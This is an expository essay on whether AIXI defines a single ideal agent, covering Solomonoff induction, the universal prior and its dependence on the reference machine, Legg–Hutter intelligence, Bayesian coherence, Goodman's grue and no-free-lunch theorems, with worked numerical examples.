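# Is there a single ideal agent? AIXI's dependence on its prior, its uncomputability and its place outside the world

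## AIXI and the idea of an ideal agent

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that begins with almost no knowledge of its surroundings, learns about them by acting and observing the results, and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. No computer can calculate AIXI's choices exactly, even in principle. Hutter offers it as a standard for practical programs to aim at, and compares it to minimax, the rule for perfect play in games such as chess. Minimax can be defined in a few lines but would take far too long to carry out, so good chess programs approximate it.

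Researchers disagree about whether intelligence in general has one such standard or many. Much of the disagreement depends on details of AIXI's definition, which uses ideas from reinforcement learning and the theory of computation.

### Agents, environments and rewards

Reinforcement learning is the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error. In its basic setting, an agent sends an action to an environment, which sends back a percept made up of an observation and a numerical reward. Each such exchange is a cycle, and the record of all past actions and percepts is the history.

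*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game. In each cycle, two coins are tossed and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. The guess is the action, how the coins land is the observation, and the reward is one dollar for a right guess and nothing for a wrong one. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess 1 every time, which is right half the time. With biased coins, a player who keeps track of the results will eventually notice the bias and change the guess.

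A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history, such as "always guess 1" or "guess whatever has come up most often so far". An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next percept, given the history and the latest action. The framework doesn't specify how the agent or the environment works inside, and it can describe almost any task. The goal is specified only through the reward, so the agent has to learn by trial and error what earns it.

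Ranking policies requires a way to add up rewards over time. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly learns to earn 0.9 in every cycle with one that explores for 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per cycle. The quick agent leads by 90 to 36 after 100 cycles, but the explorer leads by 936 to 900 after 1,000. The usual method is discounting, which multiplies a reward *i* cycles ahead by γ to the power *i*, where γ is below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 counts for about 0.42 ten cycles ahead and about 0.004 a hundred cycles ahead, so the agent in effect plans about 20 cycles ahead. Any fixed γ makes the agent too short-sighted for some task. Alternatives are to give the agent a finite lifetime and ignore everything after it, or to admit only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1. Under any of these conventions, a policy's value in an environment is its expected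 total reward there.

If an agent knew its environment's probabilities, it could use decision theory to calculate the best policy, but normally it does not know them. Hutter replaced the unknown environment with a weighted average of every environment that a computer could generate, which raises the question of what the weights should be.

### Simplicity measured in bits

A Turing machine is an idealized computer with a finite set of rules and unlimited memory. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when the right string of bits is placed in front of that machine's program. The theory fixes one universal machine, called the reference machine. The interpreter length for another machine is the number of extra bits the reference machine needs to run that machine's programs.

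The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it on the reference machine *U*:

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of program *p* in bits. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it with a loop. A long string of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because no program much shorter than the string will print it. Changing the reference machine changes a string's complexity by at most the length of an interpreter, a result called the invariance theorem.

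Ray Solomonoff, one of the ten or so people at the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name, wanted a general theory of prediction. Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, recount that he pointed the other participants to a kind of problem their plans left out, predicting how a sequence continues from its beginning. Countless rules fit any beginning. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but Legg and Hutter give a fourth-degree polynomial that produces 2, 4, 6, 8 and then 58. Preferring 10 applies Occam's razor, the advice to favour the simplest explanation that fits.

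Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, turned the razor into numbers by deriving the starting probability of a sequence from the lengths of the programs that print it. The modern version goes as follows. Feed the reference machine an endless run of fair coin tosses as though they were a program, and let *M*(*x*) be the probability that its output begins with *x*:

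$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)\text{ begins with }x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The sum covers each program that produces *x* and has no further bits after the point where *x* is complete. A given program of *n* bits has probability 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves a program's weight. The probability that *x* continues with *y* is *M*(*xy*) divided by *M*(*x*). Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, connect this sum to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory consistent with the evidence, and the sum keeps every program that fits the data. Occam preferred simple theories, and the sum gives shorter programs more weight.

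Solomonoff's formula can handle sequences that are partly regular and partly random. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered digits are the binary digits of π and whose odd-numbered digits are random. With enough data, the formula assigns a probability close to one to each correct digit of π and close to one half to each random digit.

### AIXI's equation

Solomonoff's sequences go on in the same way whatever the predictor does. An agent's surroundings respond to it, so Hutter replaced sequences with environments. A universal prior assigns each environment ν in a very large class (every computable one belongs to it) a starting weight *w*, greater than zero, with all the weights adding up to at most 1. The standard choice is 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The universal mixture, written ξ, is the average of all the environments under these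 weights:

$$\xi(e \,\|\, a) = \sum_{\nu} w_\nu\, \nu(e \,\|\, a)$$

In this formula, ν(*e* ‖ *a*) is the probability that environment ν produces the percepts *e* when the agent takes the actions *a*. AIXI is a policy that maximizes expected reward under the mixture ξ, which gave the model its original name, AIξ.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line. In cycle *k* of a lifetime of *m* cycles, AIXI takes the action

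$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over programs *q*, each a candidate for the environment. *U*(*q*, *a*₁..*a*ₘ) is the string of percepts the reference machine outputs when it runs *q* on the agent's actions. Only programs whose output matches the observations *o* and rewards *r* count, and each contributes 2 to the power of minus its length. These observations and rewards include those the agent has already received, and AIXI learns only by dropping programs that would have got any of them wrong. The equation needs no separate term for chance, because a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic ones.

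The bracket contains the reward still to come in one imagined future. To its left, sums and maxima alternate. Each sum averages over the percepts the environment might send, and each maximum picks the best action after a percept arrives. The calculation covers every possible future up to the end of the agent's life, assuming the agent chooses the best action at every step. The arg max returns the first action of the best plan. If two actions tie, either will do.

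Hutter adds that for any finite sets of actions and percepts, any long lifetime and "any reasonable *U*", the equation determines what AIXI does. Much of the later argument is about which choices of *U* are reasonable.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Legg and Hutter came to the same mathematics from a different question. They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and others and condensed them into a sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Their formula for the intelligence of a policy π follows the sentence closely:

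$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

*E* is the set of computable environments whose total reward is at most 1, *V* is the value of policy π in environment μ, and 2⁻ᴷ gives simpler environments more weight. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, gets a very low score because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in the rest. A crude learner that keeps a table of which action led to reward after which observation scores higher. AIXI has the highest possible score because Legg and Hutter built the measure from AIXI's equations.

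Even some people who like the rest of the formula object to its weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper about decisions with missing data, supports linking intelligence to performance across many environments but rejects the formula's reliance on Occam's razor.

### A worked example

Suppose that only two environments are possible. In both the agent faces a box with a left button, a right button and a light, and it lives for two cycles. The buttons are dead in the first cycle, at the end of which the light comes on, green or red. In the second cycle one button pays 1 and the other pays 0. In the Left world the left button pays, and the light is green one time in ten. In the Right world the right button pays, and the light is green nine times in ten. Let the shortest program for the Left world be 3 bits long and the shortest for the Right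 world 5 bits. (Real programs would be longer; the arithmetic is the same.)

The prior weights are 2⁻³ = 0.125 for the Left world and 2⁻⁵ = 0.03125 for the other, or 80% and 20% once normalised. An agent that had to choose at once would press left. The light then comes on green.

| | Left world | Right world |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | 3 bits | 5 bits |
| Prior weight | 0.125 | 0.03125 |
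| Probability of a green light | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Prior weight × probability | 0.0125 | 0.028125 |
| Updated weight, scaled to add up to 1 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

One observation has outweighed a two-bit difference in simplicity. Pressing left now has an expected reward of 0.31 and pressing right 0.69, so the agent presses right.

The same numbers show why the maxima and sums in AIXI's equation have to alternate. An agent that fixed its button in advance could expect a reward of at most 0.80. An agent that waits for the light will press right on green and left on red. Its expected reward is 0.69 after green, which has a probability of 0.26 under the mixture, and 0.97 after red, which has a probability of 0.74. The weighted average is 0.90. On the Legg–Hutter measure, restricted to these two worlds, "always press left" scores 0.125, while "follow the light" scores 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.03125 × 0.9, or about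 0.141, and no policy scores higher.

On a different reference machine, the Left world might still take 3 bits but the Right world 12. The prior odds for the Left world are then 512 to 1. A green light cuts them to 512 to 9, which still gives the Left world a probability of 98%, so the agent presses left. It would need to see three green lights in a row before it pressed right. This agent and the first one have seen the same light and follow the same equation, but they press different buttons because their reference machines differ.

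### How AIXI became the gold standard

Hutter's 2000 paper combined decision theory, which gives the best action when the probabilities are known, with Solomonoff's theory, which gives a way to learn unknown probabilities but not to choose actions. Hutter described the combination as parameterless and argued that it was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". He repeated in his book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) that the theory has no adjustable parameters. Its only assumption about the world is that some computable probability distribution generates it, and Hutter thinks modern physics gives strong evidence for this.

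This makes it easy to treat AIXI as the limit of capable systems. If intelligence is success across all computable environments, and AIXI has the highest possible score, then a system that keeps getting better at more things is moving towards AIXI's score, whatever its builders intended. In 2012 Hutter proposed regarding existing AI methods as approximations of AIXI, much as physicists regard limited models as approximations of a unified theory.

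Hutter could also point to algorithms designed to approximate AIXI. His 2000 paper describes a version that outperforms every agent within given limits on running time and program length, although the computation it needs doubles with every extra bit of length. A far more practical program, MC-AIXI-CTW, estimates the mixture with a data-compression method and plans by sampling possible futures. It learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pacman by trial and error, without being told the rules. These achievements are small compared with those of present-day systems, but they answered the early complaint that AIXI was only a theory.

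In their 2024 textbook *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter, Quarel and Catt still call AIXI "the theoretical gold standard for intelligent behavior". Shane Legg, who devised the intelligence measure with Hutter and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, endorses the book in one of its reviews.

### What is in dispute

Most criticism of AIXI concerns three features of its definition. First, the equation works with any universal machine as the reference machine, and *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. Second, AIXI is uncomputable, meaning that no program can work out its actions. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), no program can even converge on them by revising its answers forever, though agents that fall slightly short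 of AIXI do not have this further problem. Third, AIXI is what Leike calls a dualistic agent, which is separate from its environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts, whereas every real agent is embedded in the environment it reasons about.

There are four positions on these points. Hutter and others who defend a single ideal hold that every sufficiently capable agent approximates AIXI, or something close to it, and that the choice of reference machine matters little once enough data has come in. A rival group holds that every ideal is relative to a prior, so "AIXI" names a family of agents with no best member. Researchers who study embedded agents hold that a definition that leaves the agent out of the world cannot be the ideal for anything in the world, and that the right definition has yet to be found or will look quite different. The fourth position is that the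 limit of capable systems depends on the structure of the world and on the process that trains them, which makes it something to discover by experiment as much as by proof.

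## The case for a single ideal agent

Hutter and Legg still defend the single ideal. With twelve others, including Cole Wyeth, a younger researcher from the University of Waterloo, they wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report places all systems on a continuum of Legg–Hutter intelligence. A system with the abilities of a median human is at one point on it, and superintelligence, which would outperform large groups of human experts at virtually every task, is further along. AIXI is the endpoint, which real systems can approach only from below.

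They add that, because AIXI is a learning algorithm, a fair comparison is between a trained model and an AIXI that has already been given the same training data. A specialised method, such as a large neural network, may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, but AIXI eventually comes out ahead as the set broadens towards all computable tasks.

All this assumes that there is one AIXI to approach, but the two agents in the button example acted differently because they had different reference machines. Defenders reply that such differences have a fixed size, so enough evidence can outweigh them.

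### What a change of machine costs

The proof of the invariance theorem takes only a few lines. Let *U* and *V* be universal machines, and let *i* be an interpreter that lets *U* run *V*'s programs. Feeding *U* the string *ip* then has the same result as feeding *V* the program *p*. If *p* is the shortest program that prints *x* on *V*, then *ip* prints *x* on *U*, so

$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + \ell(i)$$

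An interpreter in the other direction gives the same inequality with *U* and *V* exchanged, so the two complexities never differ by more than the length of the longer interpreter, however long *x* is.

Rathmanner and Hutter illustrate this with a programmer who tries to cheat by designing a language that stores a long random string as a built-in variable, so that a tiny program prints it. The string is still complex on the original machine, because any interpreter for the new language has to contain the whole string.

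A similar argument works for prediction. Sterkenburg's mostly sceptical survey, *Solomonoff Induction* (2026), gives the proof in terms of log loss, a standard penalty for predictions. A predictor that gave probability *q* to what happened incurs a loss of −log₂ *q* bits, which is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter and zero for certainty. Probabilities of successive outcomes multiply and logarithms add, so the total loss on a sequence is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence.

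Now take a class of predictors μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and average them with prior weights *w* to form a mixture ξ. None of the terms in the average is negative, so the whole is at least as large as any one of them:

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad -\log_2 \xi(x) \le -\log_2 \mu_i(x) - \log_2 w_i$$

The mixture's total loss exceeds that of any rival in the class by at most minus the logarithm of the rival's prior weight. For a rival with a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits. The bound holds for every sequence of any length, wherever the sequence came from.

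Suppose that *U* can interpret *V* in 100 bits. Every program for *V* then has a counterpart on *U* that is 100 bits longer, which contributes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times as much to Solomonoff's sum. The predictor based on *U* therefore gives any sequence at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability that the predictor based on *V* gives it. Its total extra loss is at most 100 bits, however long the sequence. A predictor would lose that much by giving probability 1/2 to each of 100 outcomes that the other predictor correctly gave probability 1. Over a million outcomes, the average extra loss is at most 0.0001 bits per outcome.

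The same reasoning covers every computable predictor, including those not yet written. If the shortest program for a rival is a megabyte long, its lead over Solomonoff's predictor is at most about 8 million bits, which is large for a small data set but negligible for a trillion outcomes. Sterkenburg compares this with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's approach to induction. Reichenbach accepted that nobody could show that induction always works, but hoped to show that it works whenever any method does. The result also extends to some worlds that no computer could generate. Rathmanner and Hutter give the example of a coin whose bias is an uncomputable number. A simple program that estimates the bias from the tosses so far will predict the coin well, so Solomonoff's predictor will too.

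### Where the guarantee is empty

All 100 bits of extra loss can occur at the start. On a sequence of 20 yes-or-no outcomes, a predictor that ignores the data and always answers "fifty-fifty" loses only 20 bits, so a guarantee of losing at most 100 bits more than the best rival is worthless. For short sequences, the choice of machine can determine the prediction. Rathmanner and Hutter accept that for any short sequence and any continuation of it, some universal machine leads to a predictor that predicts that continuation.

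Once two machines are fixed, the complexities per symbol that they assign to a sequence converge as the sequence grows, as Sterkenburg explains. But if the sequence is fixed first, the machines can be chosen to make the gap between their complexities as large as one likes. Hutter answers that only contrived machines need long interpreters, but he then has to say what makes a machine natural.

### From good predictions to good estimates of value

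A bound on total loss also leads to convergence. Suppose a program generates the sequence. At each step, Solomonoff's predictor gives the correct next symbol a probability that falls short of 1. Over the whole endless sequence, these shortfalls add up to at most *K* × ln 2, where *K* is the sequence's complexity. For a sequence with a complexity of 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. The total can be finite only if the shortfalls shrink towards zero, so the predictor becomes nearly certain of each correct symbol. Solomonoff proved a similar result in 1978 for sequences with random elements, where the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones.

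Rathmanner and Hutter extend this to the distant future with a theorem that Blackwell and Dubins published in 1962. If the mixture gives the true source any weight above zero, then with probability one its probabilities for all future events, however remote, converge to the true probabilities. This supports the single ideal quite directly, because predictors built on different reference machines all approach the true probabilities and therefore one another. Convergence with probability one still allows exceptions. Sterkenburg notes that for any two of these predictors there are sequences on which their predictions never converge, although a computable source has probability zero of producing one.

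Applying the theorem to AIXI takes one more step, because an agent's actions affect what it sees. When a policy π acts in the true environment μ, the probability of a history is the probability that π chooses those actions multiplied by the probability that μ responds with those percepts. Replacing μ with the universal mixture ξ leaves the first factor unchanged and makes the second at least *w* times its previous value, where *w* is the prior weight of μ. The mixture thus gives the true process some weight, so the theorem applies to whatever history π produces. π need not be computable, so the argument covers AIXI's own policy.

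A policy's value is an expected reward, so accurate probabilities give accurate values. Suppose the rewards still to come can total at most 1. If the mixture's probability for every future event is within 0.01 of the true one, its estimate of the policy's value is also within 0.01 of the true value. As the history grows, this error tends to zero, so AIXI learns how much reward its own policy will bring.

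This convergence is on-policy, meaning it concerns only the actions the agent takes. AIXI's estimates for other actions can stay wrong forever, so a bad prior can keep it from discovering its mistake. A pure predictor doesn't have this problem, because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted.

### A derivation from principles of rational choice

Good long-run results don't show that an ideal agent must have AIXI's form, since other designs might perform equally well. In *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, Sunehag and Hutter (2011) instead start from four requirements for an agent's outward behaviour and work out how it must work internally.

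The first requirement is computability. An agent must predict a sequence by choosing among programs for the reference machine.

The second is rationality, which they define through bets. Each bet is a list of gains and losses, one for each program that might be producing the data. If the agent accepts a bet, it must reject the reverse bet or be indifferent to it. Any sum or positive multiple of acceptable bets must also be acceptable. The agent must be willing to take any bet on which it cannot lose, and it may never turn down a certain gain.

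With only two candidate programs, every bet is a point on a plane. The demands require the acceptable bets to fill one side of a line through the origin, and the slope of that line gives the agent's odds. An agent that is indifferent to a bet that wins 1 under the first program and loses 3 under the second behaves as though the first were three times as probable. For infinitely many programs, the Hahn–Banach theorem from functional analysis provides the dividing surface, and its coefficients serve as probabilities. An agent that meets these demands therefore acts as if it had probabilistic beliefs and maximized expected reward.

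The third demand, indifference, fixes the starting beliefs. The agent treats 0 and 1 as equally likely for each successive bit of a program, which gives programs the weights they have in Solomonoff's sum. The fourth, time consistency, requires the odds between two programs to stay the same when a new observation agrees with both, so the agent must update by conditional probability. Together the four demands yield Solomonoff's predictor. Replacing sequences with environments and predictions with policies yields AIXI.

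Sunehag and Hutter argue that all four are needed. Without the rationality demand, for instance, an agent could choose the same very short program every time. The proof also needs a technical assumption that the stakes shrink towards zero for programs further down the list. They call this somewhat restrictive for an acting agent and say that a further axiom can replace it.

The derivation's own example of indifference is a box that contains a carrot, an apple or an orange. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit, and then apples from oranges, gives the carrot a probability of one half and each fruit one quarter. A code with a separate letter for each item gives each of them one third. Indifference therefore gives a definite result only after someone has chosen a code, and in the derivation that code is the reference machine. The argument is a good reason to want expected-reward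 maximization and Bayesian updating in any ideal agent, but it allows a different AIXI for each machine. The claim that there is only one ideal agent therefore depends on the differences between these agents being small.

### Starting from what is already known

The defenders also have a reply about short sequences. Nobody approaches a new problem with an empty history, so Rathmanner and Hutter propose placing existing knowledge, in the extreme case all of science, in front of the new data. The combined sequence is then very long even if the new one is short, and the predictor has ample data to overcome the peculiarities of its machine. A second method, suited to knowledge in the form of a trusted theory, measures the complexity of each hypothesis by the length of its shortest program when the machine has the existing knowledge as extra input. Rathmanner and Hutter regard the two methods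 as nearly equivalent.

A predictor's history can greatly reduce the bound on its future error, as in an environment that displays the same picture over and over. Describing the picture takes about a million bits, so the initial bound on total error is of that order. After one viewing, the rest of the sequence can be described by an instruction to copy what came before, so the bound on future error drops to a small constant. By the same logic, the error bound for a predictor that has already learned science should depend only on what is new in its next problem.

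This reply shrinks the machine's influence without removing it. Evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses only if they gave that evidence different probabilities. Two hypotheses that give all of our scientific evidence the same probability keep whatever odds the reference machine gave them, even if they predict different things for tomorrow. The agent with the two buttons couldn't learn from a library of physics which one gives the reward. Rathmanner and Hutter claim only that predictions will be "mostly unaffected" by the choice of machine.

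### AIXI as a limit and a starting point

In January 2025 Wyeth published a defence of AIXI that claimed to rebut nearly all criticism of it. He has since called that claim a drastic overstatement and now defends a more modest version of the single ideal. He now thinks many of the criticisms are roughly correct but too informal to show exactly where and why AIXI falls short.

He also concedes that AIXI's prior is not a neutral state of ignorance, because the choice of reference machine encodes some knowledge. He finds this unsurprising, since a concept can be simple in one language and complicated in another. This brings him close to those who hold that every ideal depends on a prior. But he still sees AIXI as the limit point that practical agents approximate with limited computation.

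His other reason for keeping AIXI at the centre concerns how research gets done. Agent foundations is the field that tries to define mathematically what an agent is and how an ideal one would reason. Its main schools each build their own tools, but most of its researchers know at least the outline of AIXI. Wyeth's series of posts, *AIXI Agent foundations*, proposes the theory as the field's central paradigm. He wants researchers to turn AIXI's alleged defects, including its separation from the world, into precise results within the theory. He expects that many of these defects can be repaired there or will never arise in practice.

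Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI safety*, compares AIXI with present-day systems. A neural network trained to predict text is somewhat like Solomonoff's predictor, since it outputs explicit probabilities while its inner workings remain mostly opaque. Developers then train it further with rewards. Wyeth acknowledges that the likeness is imperfect, because AIXI plans by searching through its predictions, while reinforcement learning produces a policy with no visible plan. In the discussion below the post, he suggests that systems that generalize well should, in the limit, generalize somewhat like AIXI. He adds that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, and perhaps not even then.

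That suggestion is a conjecture. The theorems show that no computable predictor can beat the universal mixture by more than a constant, but they don't show that training moves a network towards the mixture. A network could become excellent at everything its makers test and remain useless elsewhere. Genewein and colleagues raise a related issue when they consider limiting the measure of intelligence to tasks of present or future human interest. They note that a strict limit would invalidate many of AIXI's optimality guarantees. Their alternative is a soft limit, which would only make the other tasks count for less.

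## The case that every ideal depends on a prior

Wyeth concedes that AIXI's prior contains some knowledge. Holders of the rival view think every prior does, and that reason can fix how an agent changes its beliefs but not which beliefs it starts with. The philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out this idea in 1926, long before AIXI, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage built on it over the next three decades.

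### What coherence requires

Ramsey and de Finetti connected beliefs to bets. Someone who is 75% sure of a claim should be willing to pay up to $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* considers an agent who is 75% sure that a claim is true and 30% sure that it is false. This agent will pay $75 for a ticket on the claim and $30 for a ticket against it. Exactly one ticket pays $100, so the agent is certain to lose $5. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and nobody can make one against an agent whose degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A similar argument supports conditionalization, the rule that new evidence should remove the possibilities it contradicts and leave the odds between the others unchanged.

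Most Bayesians accept these two rules, but the rules leave the prior almost entirely open. If a hundred ravens have all turned out black, conditionalization removes every possibility in which one of them had another colour. The next raven is black in some of the remaining possibilities and not in others, and the odds between them stay as the prior set them. Under one prior the next raven is now almost certain to be black, under another the probability that it is black has not changed, and under a third that probability has fallen.

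Subjective Bayesians accept all three priors as rational because they are coherent. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, usually the principle of indifference, which spreads belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some. Sunehag and Hutter relied on this principle when they treated 0 and 1 as equally likely for each bit of a program.

### Howson's comparison with logic

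Colin Howson (2000), in *Hume's Problem*, defends the subjective view with an argument from David Hume, who held in the eighteenth century that past observations do not justify any belief about the future. Howson accepts Hume's argument. He also concludes from it that a sound inductive inference needs, in addition to data, at least one assumption that favours some of the possibilities consistent with the data over others.

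Deductive logic works in much the same way. It guarantees that a conclusion follows from its premises, and whoever uses it has to defend the premises separately. For Howson, the laws of probability are the logic of induction and the prior is one of the premises. He claims only that no argument from observation alone can show that scientific theories are true or close to it. He doesn't think this limit makes it a mistake to rely on science, whose theories may well be true or nearly so.

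Chloé de Canson, in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*, objects to the division between starting points and updating, arguing that nobody can justify conditionalization independently of the priors it works on. If so, an agent with an unjustified prior has no justification for updating it by conditionalization either, and Howson's solution fails by its own standards. This would leave rational agents with even less in common, so it does not help the case for a single ideal.

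### The universal prior as one more assumption

Sterkenburg argues that AIXI's prior is no exception, even though it is a mixture that gives some weight to every computable environment. The mixture is sure to converge on the truth only if a computable process generates the data, which is an assumption about the world. He quotes the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that nature may not share the computational limits of statisticians. The weaker claim that the mixture does as well as any program could avoids this assumption, but the mixture is not itself a program. As the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued, no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, so every predictor that anybody can actually run misses some patterns that another program would catch.

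*Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) argues that the preference for short programs doesn't make the prior neutral either. Short programs get more weight because Solomonoff's sum feeds fair coin tosses into a universal machine. If the coin instead lands on 1 nine times out of ten, a program of ten 1s has a probability of about 0.35 and the one-bit program 0 has a probability of 0.1, so the longer program gets more weight. Yet across all universal machines, the unfair coin yields the same set of predictors as the fair one, with the same guarantees.

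These predictors converge because each gives some weight to every hypothesis in a very large class, and any representation of them has that property. The convergence theorems show that a predictor which assumes the truth lies in a certain class will succeed if that assumption is correct. Sterkenburg concludes that the theorems don't justify Occam's razor.

Sterkenburg makes a related objection to using Solomonoff's predictor as a gold standard. For any program that makes predictions, someone could choose a universal machine on which it counts as an approximation of the ideal. The advice to approximate the ideal is therefore empty until someone picks a machine, and arguments for a particular machine look to him like arguments for a particular inductive bias. He would rather have researchers examine the biases of their methods directly and ask what kinds of data those methods suit.

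### Green and grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made up the word "grue" in the 1950s to show how much depends on vocabulary. In one version, an emerald is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2050, or if it is blue and no one does. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for an emerald first examined in 2050.

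Goodman argued that the date in grue's definition doesn't make grue artificial, because which properties need a date in their definitions depends on the words we start with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before 2050 and green otherwise. Somebody who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define green as "grue if examined before 2050, and bleen otherwise", so their definition of green would include a date.

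A reference machine is such a language. Suppose one machine has a built-in instruction for green, another has one for grue, and each needs 20 extra bits to define the other property. On the first machine, the green hypothesis starts out about a million times as probable as the grue hypothesis, and on the second the odds are reversed. Examining emeralds before 2050 can't change these odds.

When the first new emerald of 2050 turns out green, the second agent will lose about 20 bits on that prediction and then drop the grue hypothesis. The invariance theorem bounds such losses by a constant but doesn't determine when they occur, and an agent that had bet everything on a blue emerald would be ruined.

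### A no-free-lunch theorem

According to the "no free lunch" theorems, no learning method beats any other on average. A simple version concerns binary sequences of length *n*. If all 2ⁿ sequences have equal weight, every rule for guessing the next bit from the bits so far gets *n*/2 guesses right on average. The number of sequences on which a rule gets exactly *k* guesses right is also the same for every rule.

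There are eight possible sequences of three bits. Two rules, "repeat" and "switch", both predict 0 for the first bit. After that, "repeat" predicts that each bit will match the one before it, and "switch" predicts that it will differ.

| Sequence | Right guesses by "repeat" | Right guesses by "switch" | Equal weights | Weights by number of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 001 | 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
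| 010 | 1 | 3 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 011 | 2 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 101 | 0 | 2 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 110 | 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 1/12 |
| 111 | 2 | 0 | 1/8 | 1/4 |

Each rule makes 12 right guesses across the eight sequences, an average of 1.5 per sequence. It gets all three bits right on one sequence, two right on three sequences, one right on three and none right on one. This is because a rule and its record of hits and misses together determine the sequence. For example, if the rule guessed 0 and was wrong, the bit was 1. There are eight possible records and eight sequences, so each record occurs exactly once.

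All this assumes the equal weights in the fourth column. Under them, a sequence that begins 00 is as likely to continue with 1 as with 0, so earlier bits don't help predict later ones. Equal weighting is the only weighting under which every rule ties. If one bit were more likely than the other after some beginning, a rule that guessed that bit would have an advantage. The weighting in the last column, for example, gives a probability of 1/4 to each possible number of 1s, from zero to three, and divides it evenly among the sequences with that many. Now "repeat" averages 1.83 right guesses and "switch" only 1.17. A weighting that gave 1/4 each to 010 and 101 and 1/12 to each of the others would reverse the two scores.

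In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published a well-known theorem of this kind about optimization algorithms, which try some of the available options to find the best one. The theorem assumes that an algorithm never tries the same option twice. Sterkenburg cautions that every such result depends on precise definitions of the learning problem and of success, and that some free lunches exist if the standard of success is weak enough.

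### Hibbard's two results on measured intelligence

In *Bias and No Free Lunch in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2011), Bill Hibbard argued that Legg–Hutter intelligence depends on both the machine and the weights. He had given the proofs in an earlier paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008).

He first shows that a suitable reference machine can make almost the whole measure depend on any one environment. The machine runs the chosen environment when its program is the single bit 1. If a program begins with eleven 0s, the machine removes them and runs the rest as an ordinary universal machine would. All other programs fail. The chosen environment then has weight 1/2, and all the others together have less than 0.001.

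If the chosen environment is a game of chess against a fixed opponent and Deep Blue always wins, Deep Blue scores about 0.5, while an agent that learns everything except chess scores less than 0.001. Hibbard describes an environment that contains a table of AIXI's first moves and gives AIXI no reward for any of them, but gives another agent full reward. If the measure uses a machine built around that environment, the other agent can also score higher than an AIXI that uses the original machine.

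Such machines are contrived, but you can't always tell from the length of an interpreter. An eleven-bit interpreter is enough to run any ordinary program on the new machine. An interpreter that runs the new machine's programs on an ordinary one has to contain a description of the favoured environment, which is short if that environment is simple.

The second result is a no-free-lunch theorem for agents. Hibbard replaced Turing machines with machines that have a finite number of states and can never return to an earlier state. If all machines with the same number of states get the same weight, every agent has the same intelligence, which is the average of the possible rewards. With rewards of 0 and 1, a brilliant agent and a random one both score 0.5. The proof pairs environments that are identical except for the reward for one action in one state. An agent visits that state at most once and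 behaves identically in both environments until then, so neither reward is more likely than the other. Hibbard thinks the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

Hibbard still tried to find a good way to measure intelligence. He wanted weights that make the past informative about the future, and he proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical operations, since numbers describe so much of the physical world. He also set a minimum program length so that no single environment could dominate. He doubted that a test should favour simple environments, because the programs in a test are questions rather than answers. Longer programs are harder questions, so they arguably deserve more weight.

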